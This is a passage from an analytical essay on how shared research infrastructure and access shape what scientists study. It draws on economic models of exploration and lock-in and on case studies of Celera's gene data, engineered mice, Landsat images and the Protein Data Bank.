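In Hooker's account, cost holds researchers back. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that accurate, free information can also hold people back, even when everyone behaves rationally.

In their model, a group of researchers chooses among projects of unknown value over two rounds. They choose in turn and can see what others have picked. After the first round, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried. Several researchers can work on the same project without reducing its value to each other. One example has five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

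With no information at the start, the researchers spread out and try all five projects. Each expects to earn 3.6 in the first round. There is a 67% chance that at least one project is worth 15. In the second round everyone moves to the best project found, which is worth 11.0 on average, so each researcher expects about 14.6 in total.

Now suppose that a database reveals at the start that one project is worth 6. A researcher who picks it twice earns 12 for certain. One who explores while the others pick the known project expects 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, since there is a 20% chance of finding a 15 and the 6 remains available otherwise. The total is only 11.4, so nobody explores. All five earn 12 instead of 14.6, and they never find a project worth 15. A lone explorer would have given up 0.6 in expected earnings but raised the other four's combined expected earnings by 7.2,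 a benefit that explorers have no reason to count because they don't receive it.

The outcome depends heavily on which project the database reveals. If it reveals a worthless one, the researchers explore the other four and have a 59% chance of finding a 15. If it reveals a 15, everyone takes it and earns 30. The harm comes from revealing a project that works fairly well. The outcome also depends on how common great projects are. If they are common, individuals do better by exploring, and if they are very rare, the group loses nothing by sticking with the revealed project.

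Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model with 180 participants, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden in five mountains. Revealing a medium-value gem cut the group's earnings by about 5% compared with revealing nothing, and cut its chance of finding the most valuable kind by 56%. Revealing a low-value gem made no significant difference.

They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genes behind 3,864 diseases. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where they had found only weak candidates. For example, a 1982 study moderately linked one gene to Tangier disease, which causes extremely low HDL cholesterol. That gene then attracted much of the attention, and scientists didn't identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Gardner syndrome, a colon disease, had a similar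 number of publications, but its early leads were weak. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

Diseases with promising early leads might also differ in other ways, so Hoelzemann and colleagues also used the fact that genes shared with mice are cheaper to study and tend to get attention first. This confirmed the result. One weakness is that they measure success with a score that depends partly on how many sources support a gene's link to the disease, so a "breakthrough" partly reflects how much attention the gene has received. They do show that the score rises with patents and approved drugs.

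Competition weakens the effect. The loss of exploration roughly halved when only three players could profit from the same mountain, and disappeared when only one could. Science is probably closer to the uncompetitive end of this range, since Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects receive about 79% as many citations as the first project.

Unlike the database in the model, an interpretability platform mainly makes an option easier to use and does not reveal its value, but it creates a similar temptation. If sparse autoencoders are a fairly good method, free dictionaries give each researcher more reason to use them and leave the search for a better method to someone else.

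### Arthur's adoption model

People may also choose a method simply because others already use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how chance can then decide which of two technologies wins. The model carries over easily to research methods. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses method A or method B for good. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but every earlier user makes a method more valuable to the next person. In research, they do this by writing tutorials, fixing bugs and later refereeing papers.

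For somebody who prefers B, the payoffs are:

payoff from A = a + s·n_A

payoff from B = b + s·n_B

Here *a* and *b* are the values of the two methods to this person before counting other users, with *b* greater than *a*. The numbers of earlier users are n_A and n_B, and *s* is the benefit that each of them brings. This person chooses A anyway when a + s·n_A is greater than b + s·n_B. Rearranging gives:

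n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

So what matters is A's lead. It has to exceed the strength of the person's preference divided by the benefit per user.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is worth 7 to this person, B is worth 10, and each earlier user adds 0.4. The threshold is 3 / 0.4 = 7.5, so A needs a lead of eight users. In the table, B stays at 12 users while A grows.

| Users of A | A's lead | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Choice |
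|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 11.8 | 14.8 | B |
| 16 | 4 | 13.4 | 14.8 | B |
| 19 | 7 | 14.6 | 14.8 | B |
| 20 | 8 | 15.0 | 14.8 | A |
| 70 | 58 | 35.0 | 14.8 | A |

Once A leads by eight, people who prefer A and people who prefer B both choose A, and the lead can only grow. This lock-in becomes harder to undo as more people join. In the table's fourth row, a grant worth a little over 0.2 would be enough to get the next person to choose B. Fifty users later, the grant would have to be worth more than 20.2.

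Before lock-in, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead over B by one. If the payoffs for people who prefer A mirror those for people who prefer B, one method will reach a lead of eight after 64 arrivals on average, and each method wins half the time. If A instead begins with four users and B with none, A's probability of winning rises to (4 + 8) / 16, or 75%, even though newcomers are still equally likely to prefer either method. A well-resourced laboratory could easily provide this head start by releasing finished tools for one method.

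So far neither method is better, and lock-in disappoints only half the people. Arthur also considered a case in which everyone would be better off with B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the numbers. A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions. B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 with every ten. After 30 adoptions the two would be worth the same, and after 90 B would be worth 31 and A only 19. But the first user compares 10 with 4 and chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, so nobody adopts B.

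The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected that people are not so short-sighted. If B has an owner, the owner can sell it below cost until it catches on and profit later. More generally, people who foresee that B will be better have a reason to coordinate on it. Puffert replies that the interesting cases are those where they cannot foresee this, because lock-in may happen before anyone knows how good the methods will become. A research method also usually has no owner who could profit from promoting it, so a funder would have to take that role. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) suggested this when it raised the possibility that a central authority might pay people to explore promising but unpopular technologies.

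Arthur's model is more restrictive than research in some respects, because scientists can change methods or use two at once and his adopters cannot. In the early version of the paper, both technologies can also survive if extra users eventually stop adding any benefit. A research group may gain a lot from the first hundred users of a library and little from the next thousand.

Some infrastructure helps both methods. Suppose probes and sparse autoencoders run on the same software, and every user of either helps improve it. This benefit then appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so A's lead brings no advantage. Whether shared tools produce lock-in therefore depends partly on how specific they are to one method.

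### It depends on what researchers share and who governs it

Anyone who builds infrastructure makes some decisions on behalf of its users. A store of recorded activations commits them to a model and a set of inputs, but leaves them free to train probes or look for features, curved surfaces or structures nobody has named. A dictionary of features fixes the units of analysis, and a benchmark goes further by fixing what counts as a good answer. On this view, it makes little sense to ask about the effect of shared infrastructure in general, because archives are likely to leave a field open and benchmarks are likely to narrow it.

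In the sociological version of this argument, Star and Ruhleder (1996) maintain in *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* that something is infrastructure only in relation to somebody's work. A cook treats the water supply as part of the kitchen, while a plumber treats it as the job to be done. The internet is of little use to a blind person who has no Braille terminal. New infrastructure also inherits the limits of what came before it, as when engineers lay optical fibre along old railway lines. Star and Ruhleder warn that talking about a tool as though it served everyone equally may let one powerful group's agenda become the standard without anyone deciding that it should.

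Star and Ruhleder's evidence comes from the Worm Community System, which failed. Computer scientists and biologists built it in the early 1990s for the roughly 1,400 scientists who studied the nematode *C. elegans*. It combined a genetic map, research notes, a directory and a newsletter. Star and Ruhleder visited 25 laboratories and interviewed more than 100 biologists. The designers had consulted their users, and most of the biologists said they liked the system, but most had not signed on. Skills and equipment varied widely, and many laboratories relied on one "computer person", often a student. Meanwhile the World Wide Web arrived, and many of the biologists turned to that instead.

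Channing and Ghosh (2025), who want to reform scientific benchmarks, make a related argument about scores in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*. They describe a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately, although the forces it had learned were nothing like Newton's. It would have scored well on a benchmark for predicting orbits, but would have been a failure for a scientist who wanted to understand gravity. They still see value in benchmarks. They credit CASP, a recurring contest in predicting protein structures, with organising a whole research community around a well-chosen problem, and they want more contests on problems that are holding back many fields. They also want research communities to own their infrastructure, because a few privileged institutions now control much of it.

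The platform builders have partial answers on governance. Bau proposes the US National Science Foundation as a neutral first host for NDIF, with several independent providers later. Neuronpedia's licence lets dissatisfied users leave with a copy of the code and data, which protects them if the owner closes or neglects the platform. But they can't take the other users with them, so in Arthur's terms adoption of their copy starts again from zero.

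A harder problem for this view is that no archive is entirely neutral. Somebody chose which records to make, and the easiest ones often came first, as with studies of genes that humans share with mice. An archive of gene studies can then steer researchers just as Hoelzemann and colleagues describe, even without a score. "It depends" could also fit any outcome, so to be worth holding, the view has to predict that archives will keep attracting new kinds of question and that benchmarks will concentrate a field's methods.

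### Five cruxes

The disagreement comes down to five questions that the history of a field could help to answer.

1. Does access change who does research, and what they work on? A platform might bring in a thousand newcomers who all do what the existing researchers were doing.

2. Does an archive stay open to new questions? The best sign would be important uses that the people who deposited the records could not have had in mind. Gaps that persist because some records are expensive to make would count against it.

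3. Does a benchmark narrow a field's methods? Counting methods is not enough, because researchers ought to converge on a method that really is better. It matters whether the alternatives lost after a fair trial. Donoho, for one, believes that other designs could have matched AlexNet, the neural network whose victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest drew the field towards deep learning. Koch and colleagues have measured a related kind of narrowing, the concentration of machine-learning research on a few datasets.

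4. Can a field leave a dominant method? In Arthur's model it can't, once the lead is large enough. Hooker's own history shows that AI researchers did eventually leave rule-based systems for neural networks, but only after a long delay and with help from the video-game industry. The length of the delay may matter more than whether escape is possible, especially for safety researchers who need results before the next generation of models.

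5. Are the field's yardsticks sound? Donoho's whole argument assumes that a higher score means progress. If the score measures the wrong thing, easy comparison helps everyone make the same mistake faster.

### The selection problem

These questions are hard to answer from history because people remember the successes. Arguments for shared infrastructure almost always mention the Protein Data Bank and ImageNet, but rarely the Worm Community System. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer from 1985, is now mostly a curiosity, and its maker went bankrupt after government funding ran out. A list of famous platforms therefore makes building one look less risky than it is. Funders may also choose fields that are already about to advance quickly, in which case the platform gets credit for progress that would have happened without it.

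Comparisons between methods have the same problem, because today's dominant method reflects years of work by many people, while a neglected rival has only a few papers. Arthur suggests that history should contain discarded technologies that might have been as good as the winners with equal development. The steam car is one candidate. Petrol cars gained a small lead in the United States in the late 1890s, and manufacturers then improved them for decades, so their present superiority is little evidence of which engine had more potential in 1895.

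Critics of shared tools select their examples too. Neural networks are a famous example of a good idea that the computers of the day held back. Presumably the same computers also held back many bad ideas, but people rarely write about those. If most neglected ideas deserved neglect, a tool that concentrates effort may do more good than Hooker's examples suggest.

Comparisons within one field reduce the problem because they can include obscure cases as well as famous ones. Hoelzemann and colleagues compared thousands of diseases, most of them obscure. Heidi Williams studied access itself in a similar way, comparing human genes whose sequences the company Celera had restricted with genes that had been free to use from the start.

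## Genomics: did free access change who did research and what they studied?

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and its sequence is the order of its chemical units, which come in four kinds. Biologists have deposited sequences in GenBank, a free public archive in the United States, since 1982. But laboratories had reason to work on a new sequence before competitors saw it, and US policy for genome researchers allowed them six months to release it.

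The Human Genome Project, the publicly funded effort to sequence all human DNA, cut this delay to about a day. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new sequence data on an open website within 24 hours. Laboratories that ignored these Bermuda Principles could expect this to count against them when they next applied for a grant.

Two years later the project gained a competitor, Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter. Celera began sequencing the genome in 1999 and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could view the data on its website or order a free DVD, but only after agreeing not to redistribute the data or use them commercially. Companies that wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, reports that pharmaceutical companies paid $5–15 million a year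 for access, and universities $7,500–15,000 for each laboratory. Everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and give them away, but Venter said the drug companies didn't want to wait.

### What Celera's terms did to research

For a year or two, some human gene sequences came with conditions and others were free, which created something close to an experiment. Williams followed 27,882 genes, recording when each sequence became available, whether Celera had it first, and what researchers had done with it by 2009. Celera held 1,682 of them, about 6%. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of these in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003.

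The simplest comparison is with the 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft.

| Outcome | Celera genes | Public genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene linking it to a trait or disease, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

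If the Celera genes had kept pace with the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more diagnostic tests.

This comparison overstates the effect because the genes were not equally promising. Part of the public project had targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, and Celera's genes were more often the ones left over. Williams controlled for this using the number of papers on each gene in every year from 1970 to 2000, a measure of how promising the gene had looked before anyone sequenced it. This shrinks the gap in papers from 0.88 per gene to 0.33, or about 15% of the average. The gap in diagnostic tests falls to 1.4 percentage points, nearly a quarter of the average, and the gap in tentative links hardly changes. Controlling for each gene's position in the genome makes little further difference. Williams summarizes the effect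 as a fall of 20 to 30%, although the individual estimates with controls range from about 12% to 35%.

Williams then compared each gene before and after it became free. The number of papers on a Celera gene rose in the first year after its release and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had only been holding back finished papers until Celera's terms lapsed, the increase would have been brief.

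The cleanest test compares only Celera genes, those released in 2002 with those released in 2003. Earlier papers on a gene did not predict its release year, so which genes spent the extra year under Celera's terms was close to random. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers per year, but several years later the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits. The results are consistent with researchers losing a year of work on a gene for each extra year of restriction and never catching up.

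The reason for this isn't obvious, since the sequences were equally free after 2003. NBER's *How Intellectual Property Rights Affect Innovation* (2011), a summary of the study, suggests that research has increasing returns, meaning that each discovery about a gene makes the next one easier. Suppose a biologist in 2004 was choosing between two similar genes. If somebody had already linked one of them to an eye disease, the biologist would know which tissue to examine and which patients to recruit. For the other gene, the biologist would have only the sequence. This resembles the head start in Arthur's adoption model, except that the leader in his model pulls further ahead, while the genes released later stayed about a year behind.

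Celera let academics use the data free for non-commercial work, so it is also surprising that the terms deterred so many of them. Williams suggests that many didn't know what the terms allowed. One scientist was unsure whether the ban on redistribution extended to her own graduate students. This was also the height of the biotechnology boom, when many academics hoped their research would lead to a product. Companies risked having their ideas copied, because they had to describe them to Celera to negotiate a licence and Celera developed tests of its own. They also usually negotiated after they had paid for the research, which left them in a weak position.

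Some researchers who avoided Celera's genes presumably worked on other genes instead, so total research may have fallen by less than these figures suggest, or not at all. Either way, a temporary and fairly mild restriction changed which genes people studied. The study does not show that science would have been better off without Celera. The public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after the company appeared, and many observers credit the competition with the speedup.

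### Why gene patents had no comparable effect

Patents are a more familiar way to restrict the use of a gene, but they do not appear to have held back later work as Celera's terms did. Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, linked the gene sequences in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes looked more valuable than other genes even before they were patented, so a simple comparison would have made patents look harmless or even helpful, just as it made Celera's terms look worse than they were. Sampat and Williams instead compared genes whose applications succeeded with genes whose applications failed. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make some grants partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found no important effect on later research and products, on average.

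Both results can be true because the two restrictions work differently. A patented sequence is published, so any researcher can read it without signing anything. The owner then has to find infringers and decide whether to pursue them, and a university's lawyers may never notice the patent. Celera required researchers to agree to a contract before they saw the data, and university lawyers would certainly notice that contract. It barred researchers from sharing the data with colleagues who had not agreed to it.

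The comparisons also measure different effects. Williams compared restricted genes with free ones, while Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in refused ones. A cautious company might have avoided both groups while the applications were pending. Their result suggests that granting one more patent does little harm, but it can't show how much research there would have been if nobody had been able to patent genes.

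### Opening access to engineered mice

Celera's case shows that access affects how much research a gene attracts. It is weaker evidence about who does that research, or whether they try anything new. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) examined a dispute over laboratory mice that provides better evidence on both questions.

Geneticists study human disease in mice whose genes they have altered. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of altering them. One inserts genes that make the mice, called Oncomice, prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, switches off a gene in a chosen tissue. To use either kind of mouse, a university was supposed to sign a licence that required annual reports to DuPont, limited the sharing of mice between laboratories, and gave DuPont a share of the revenue from any later product. Few universities signed, but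 engineering a new mouse instead took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

After years of pressure from academics, DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) covering Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and Oncomice in July 1999. Academics could now obtain the mice under a simple free licence, and DuPont dropped its claims on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, would supply the animals.

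Every new type of mouse has a paper that first described it, and researchers who use the mouse normally cite that paper. Murray and colleagues therefore counted citations to the papers behind 130 mice that the agreements covered and 2,041 that they did not. Most of the second group were *knock-out* mice, in which a chosen gene no longer works. The University of Utah had patented that technique too, but it never enforced the patent, and the mice had been available at cost throughout. If citations to the papers on DuPont's mice rose more after the agreements than citations to papers of the same age on the other mice, the agreements were probably the reason.

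Citations to the newly opened mice rose by about 30% relative to the others. The increase was 22% in the first three years after a short adjustment period and 43% later. Murray and colleagues then divided the citations by whether they came from someone or something new to that mouse.

| Type of citation | New to the mouse | Already linked to the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13% |
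| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Keyword | +26% | −7.5% |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

The changes for established senior authors and established keywords are too small to distinguish from zero. The keywords are the best evidence that the research itself broadened. An indexing service assigns them, so authors can't make their work look more original by picking unusual ones. If the agreements had only produced more of the same work, established keywords should have risen along with new ones.

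The two agreements also had different effects. Before 1998, Cre-lox mice were hard to get. The Jackson Laboratory had been distributing Oncomice since the early 1990s in defiance of DuPont, so the main obstacle to using them was the threat of a legal claim on later products. The Cre-lox agreement more than doubled the mice's citations in basic-research journals but did not increase them in applied journals. The Oncomouse agreement raised citations in applied journals by 57% and barely changed them in basic ones. These figures are rough because the sample included only 28 Cre-lox mice, but they make sense, since basic researchers needed access to the animals and applied researchers needed assurance that DuPont would not claim their later products.

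Openness may lead people to stop making mice that everyone else can use for free, but *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016), the published version of the study, found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice.

"New" here means only new to a particular mouse. A senior author who had never cited that mouse may still have run a well-funded laboratory in the same field for twenty years, and a keyword new to the mouse may be common in the rest of biology. The agreements clearly spread the use of each mouse to a wider range of researchers and topics, but it is less clear that they brought in people who would otherwise have been shut out of mouse genetics.

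### Cheaper satellite images

A study from outside biology comes closer to that question, because it separates rich institutions and countries from poorer ones. It looks at Landsat, a NASA programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. In 1985 the US government handed Landsat to a private operator, which charged $4,400 per image and prohibited sharing. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images. A project that compared three places at two dates needed six images, so it would have cost $26,400 before 1995 and $15,000 after, or much less if a colleague already had the images.

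*Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) examines about 24,000 papers that used or referred to Landsat data. The number of these papers was flat while a private operator ran Landsat and rose quickly after 1995, while publications in earth and environmental science as a whole showed no such change in trend.

To test whether the new terms caused the rise, they divided the Earth into blocks the size of one image, about 115 miles on each side. Because of clouds and technical faults, some blocks had many good images by 1985 and others had few. Cheaper images should matter most where there were many to buy. Papers on the well-covered blocks roughly tripled relative to papers on the others, and highly cited papers rose sixfold. The chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by only about half, which suggests many of the additional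 papers were about places someone else was studying in the same year.

Researchers at universities ranked between 50th and 200th in the world increased their output more than those in the top 50, and researchers in lower-income countries increased theirs more than those in rich ones. Many of the institutions that first used Landsat after 1995 were in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China.

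These newcomers also studied different things. Teams with no earlier Landsat user introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for teams with at least one experienced user. This was partly because newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was 15% more likely to cover a new place. They also tended to work closer to home. Outside the United States, the average distance between the authors and a newly studied place was about 3,200 km, and it would have been about 5,800 km if experienced users had studied those places instead. Newcomers' abstracts contained an average of 2.5 words that had never appeared in a Landsat abstract before, compared with 1.7 for experienced users. One group of new terms concerned *Oncomelania*, a freshwater snail that spreads the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in parts of China, where researchers have an obvious reason to look for its habitat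 in satellite images.

The evidence that new people brought new topics has no comparison group, so it is weaker than the evidence that output rose. A "newcomer" team might consist entirely of young researchers who would have entered the field anyway, and young researchers often choose new topics. Still, the evidence suggests one way that who participates can affect what a field studies, since people in different surroundings have different questions and some will pursue them if they can afford the data.

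### Most papers still went to familiar genes

In 2011 Edwards and colleagues found that the kinases researchers studied most, within a family of proteins that includes many drug targets, had stayed much the same for decades, even after the human sequence became public. This suggests that the cost of data was not the main thing keeping biologists to a few genes. Edwards and colleagues suggested that scientists prefer to stay within their own expertise, that funders and reviewers regard work on an unknown protein as a poor risk, and that universities promote people who get results quickly. *Functionally Enigmatic Genes*, a 2014 study of genes active in the brain, reported that more than a third of protein-coding genes had almost no literature or known function.

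Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, extended the question to all human protein-coding genes. They found that the inequality in papers per gene had stayed constant since 2000. Genes first reported by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature published in 2015. On average, each of these genes therefore received about five times as much attention as each of the rest, more than a decade after all the sequences became free.

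To find out why, Stoeger and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the number of papers on each gene from 430 of its physical, chemical and biological properties. The predicted ranking of the genes had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking, where 1 would be perfect. Predictions from just 15 of the properties were almost as accurate. These included the gene's length, how much of its product cells make, and whether that product repels water. Biologists had long suspected that such properties made a gene easy or hard to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. For example, a protein that is abundant in many tissues is easier to find and purify.

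Adding the year scientists first reported each gene raised the correlation to 0.75. Adding instead the number of papers on the matching genes in mice, flies and other laboratory organisms raised it to 0.87. If nobody has studied the mouse version of a gene, people are unlikely to study the human version either.

Popular genes are more likely to be important, but not by enough to explain how much more attention they get. The genes with the most attention were three to five times as likely as those with the least to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a common disease, but they received about thirteen times as much attention. Funding followed the same pattern. The model predicted how much the NIH spent on a gene much better from the gene's physical properties and the history of its animal counterparts (correlation 0.70) than from its known links to disease (0.43).

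A young scientist who wants to work on a neglected gene therefore has little support. Stoeger and colleagues warn that this choice may put the scientist's career at risk. Even grant programmes for exploratory work favoured familiar genes, and 5% of genes accounted for half the papers from those programmes, as in the wider literature. Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the pace of research then, biologists would need at least fifty years to study every gene adequately.

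Newer work finds that papers are spread only slightly more evenly across human proteins than they were a decade earlier. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measures the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is 0 if every protein has the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a single protein has them all. It fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022, and no country's income distribution is nearly that unequal. The number of papers on a protein up to 2013 closely predicted how many it would gain in the next nine years, with a correlation of 0.94.

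These figures are compatible with progress on obscure proteins. Phan and colleagues divided each paper among the proteins it mentioned, and by this count the median protein had the equivalent of 14 papers in 2013 and 34 in 2022, a larger gain in nine years than in all the years before. The average rose from 143 to 277, a smaller proportional increase. The literature grew so much that even neglected proteins gained a fair amount, although famous ones gained far more in absolute terms.

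### Where the neglected genes drop out

*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, a 2024 study, traced where neglected genes drop out between the experiment and the literature. These genes were frequent hits in experiments that measure thousands of genes at once, without anyone choosing among them, but researchers dropped them when they wrote up the results. Phan and colleagues add that authors have little incentive to put an unfamiliar gene in a title or abstract.

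Better tools alone are unlikely to spread researchers' attention to neglected genes. A tool that covers every gene does produce first records for the obscure ones. Between 2013 and 2022, 6,800 human proteins received their first experimental record of a molecular function in a standard database, and for 43% of them the record came only from large-scale experiments. But such records usually contain very little. For 36% of the proteins with any record of this kind, the only entry was that the protein binds to another protein, which is true of a great many proteins. Researchers still have to follow up each lead with a slower and more expensive study, and at that stage they again favor the genes that were already well studied.

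Habit probably doesn't explain all of those preferences. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared heavily studied genes with little-studied ones. The little-studied genes tended to be younger in evolutionary terms, so a mouse or a fly is less likely to have a usable counterpart. They were also less active on average and more often confined to a few tissues. When Eswaran and colleagues considered these properties together, a gene's average activity had the strongest association with its number of papers. A gene that is only weakly active, and only in one kind of cell, is harder to study and may also matter less to the body as a whole, so some of the inequality in attention is probably sensible. The study can't show how much, because it found only a correlation between these properties and attention.

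### Why access did not spread attention

The studies of Celera, the mice and Landsat all found that easier access raised output, and the last two found that it brought in new people and new topics. Yet the distribution of attention across human genes hardly changed. These results are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Williams could detect the effect of Celera's terms because they applied to some genes and not others. From 2003 the sequence of every gene was equally free, so access no longer gave researchers a reason to prefer one gene to another. Their choice then depended on the other things a project needs, such as antibodies, a suitable mouse, earlier papers to build on and reviewers who know of the gene, all of which were more plentiful for genes that were already popular. Existing knowledge can hold back exploration even when it is accurate and free, as in the streetlight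 model of Hoelzemann and colleagues.

Free access to the genome let more people do research and increased what they produced, but most of the reasons for choosing a familiar gene remained. This doesn't show that the public genome failed to broaden biology, because nobody knows how concentrated research would have become if the sequence had stayed private. It might well have been even more concentrated, since companies and well-funded laboratories would have bought access mainly to the genes with obvious commercial value.

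Some funders and researchers have since tried to address those reasons directly. Illuminating the Druggable Genome, which began in 2017, focused on three families of proteins that drugs can readily act on. A more recent program, Find My Understudied Genes, encourages researchers to report the obscure genes in their own results and to design experiments around them. Phan and colleagues found no marked fall in inequality by 2022, although five years is a short time to build up the kinds of reagents, animal models and earlier findings that have accumulated for popular genes since the 1980s.

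## Structural biology: did a public archive stay open to new questions?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene's sequence, but until recently they had to determine the shape by experiment. They usually do this with X-ray crystallography, in which they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and calculate the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. A single structure could take years. The Protein Data Bank has collected these structures since 1971, long enough to show whether researchers keep finding new uses for an archive.

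### From seven structures to compulsory deposit

In the 1960s, a researcher who wanted another laboratory's atomic coordinates had to wait for punched cards or magnetic tapes to arrive by post. At a symposium in June 1971, the crystallographer Walter Hamilton offered to keep a central copy of such data at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. He then flew to England to enlist Olga Kennard, who ran a similar archive for small molecules. The Protein Data Bank opened that October with seven structures, according to *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014).

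Depositing structures was voluntary at first. Hamilton's successor, Tom Koetzle, wrote to crystallographers about the archive. But a laboratory that had spent years on a protein had a reason to keep the coordinates to itself while it looked for further findings. In 1992 the archive still held fewer than 1,000 structures.

By then some crystallographers had spent years campaigning for a rule that would require authors to deposit their data. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals, and Fred Richards circulated a petition that almost 200 people signed (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020, *The data universe of structural biology*). A committee of the International Union of Crystallography debated the rule for several years and in 1989 published a compromise, under which authors should deposit their coordinates but could ask the archive to delay the release and didn't have to deposit the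 underlying X-ray measurements. Journals adopted the rule gradually. In the early 1990s the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences became the first funder to impose it.

Depositing the measurements became compulsory only in 2008. *Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review* (Joosten, Soueidan and colleagues, 2013) found that 99.8% of the crystal structures deposited between 2011 and 2013 came with both coordinates and measurements. The genome laboratories settled the Bermuda Principles at a single meeting, but far fewer laboratories had to agree than in structural biology.

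Changing the file format took almost as long. The original format gave each line 80 characters, the width of a punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file. Archive staff had to split a ribosome, the large molecular machine that builds proteins, across several files. A committee introduced a better format, mmCIF, in 1996, but users resisted it because the old format was easy to read and hundreds of programs depended on it. In 2011 the main software developers agreed to switch together, which ended this mild case of the lock-in that Arthur described. The archive has required mmCIF for crystal structures since 2019.

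Requiring measurements also made it possible to check the coordinates. In 2008, critics alleged that twelve published structures rested on fabricated data. The archive's managers convened specialists, who ran several tests on all of the about 70,000 structures it then held. The tests could identify the suspect ones. The archive now produces a quality report for every new structure, and many journals ask authors to submit it with their papers.

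### What the archive costs, and who supplies it

By January 2025 the archive held more than 230,000 structures. Centres in the United States, Europe and Asia run it jointly. In 2023 the US centre budgeted $2.8 million for checking and processing new structures, $2.2 million for preserving old ones and $2.5 million for distributing structures, a total of $7.5 million. Processing a new structure cost about $420. Burley, Berman and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Protein Data Bank* that determining a structure costs $100,000 on average, a figure they consider conservative. At that price, replacing the archive would cost more than $20 billion.

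Grants fund the archive, and reviewers reconsider them every three to five years. Rutgers' *As the Protein Data Bank Thrives, Its Funding Is Renewed* announced one renewal, of $49.4 million for the US centre. Each centre has its own funders, so the archive would probably survive if one funder withdrew.

More than 60,000 structural biologists have contributed to the archive, and in 2021 contributors worked in 53 countries and territories. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* (2024) attributes about 19% of the structures deposited in 2022 to China. This wide participation also depended on access to the expensive equipment still needed to determine a structure. Before 2000, most crystallographers used X-ray machines in their own laboratories, but between 2017 and 2021 only about 7% of new crystal structures came from such machines. The rest relied on synchrotrons, large public facilities that produce very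 bright X-rays and grant researchers time to use them.

### Uses beyond crystallography

In 1971, almost everyone who used the archive also deposited structures in it. Its users now number in the millions, and structural biologists probably make up less than 1% of them.

Crystallographers themselves found one of the archive's most important uses, which is to help solve new structures. Their detectors record the strength of each scattered ray but not its phase, the relative timing of the waves, which they need to calculate the positions of the atoms. If the archive holds a similar protein, its structure can supply a first guess at the phases. This method, called *molecular replacement*, accounted for about 85% of the crystal structures in the archive in 2022. It may make relatives of known proteins easier to solve without helping with entirely new shapes.

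Computational biologists compared and classified the structures, and a new field, structural bioinformatics, grew out of this work. Drug companies used the structures to design molecules that fit a chosen protein. US regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs between 2010 and 2018, and the archive held structures for about 88% of the proteins those drugs act on. Economists have used the archive's records to study how competition affects scientists.

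Berman, Vallat and Lawson note that researchers in the 1960s already hoped a collection of structures would help with prediction, and predicting structures by computer became the archive's most famous use. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that eventually succeeded, is therefore weaker evidence of openness to unforeseen questions than the economists' work. But nobody in 1971 could have planned for its method. The archive stored coordinates without prescribing how anyone should analyse them, so the same records could serve crystallographers in the 1970s and a neural network fifty years later.

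### CASP, a test with hidden answers

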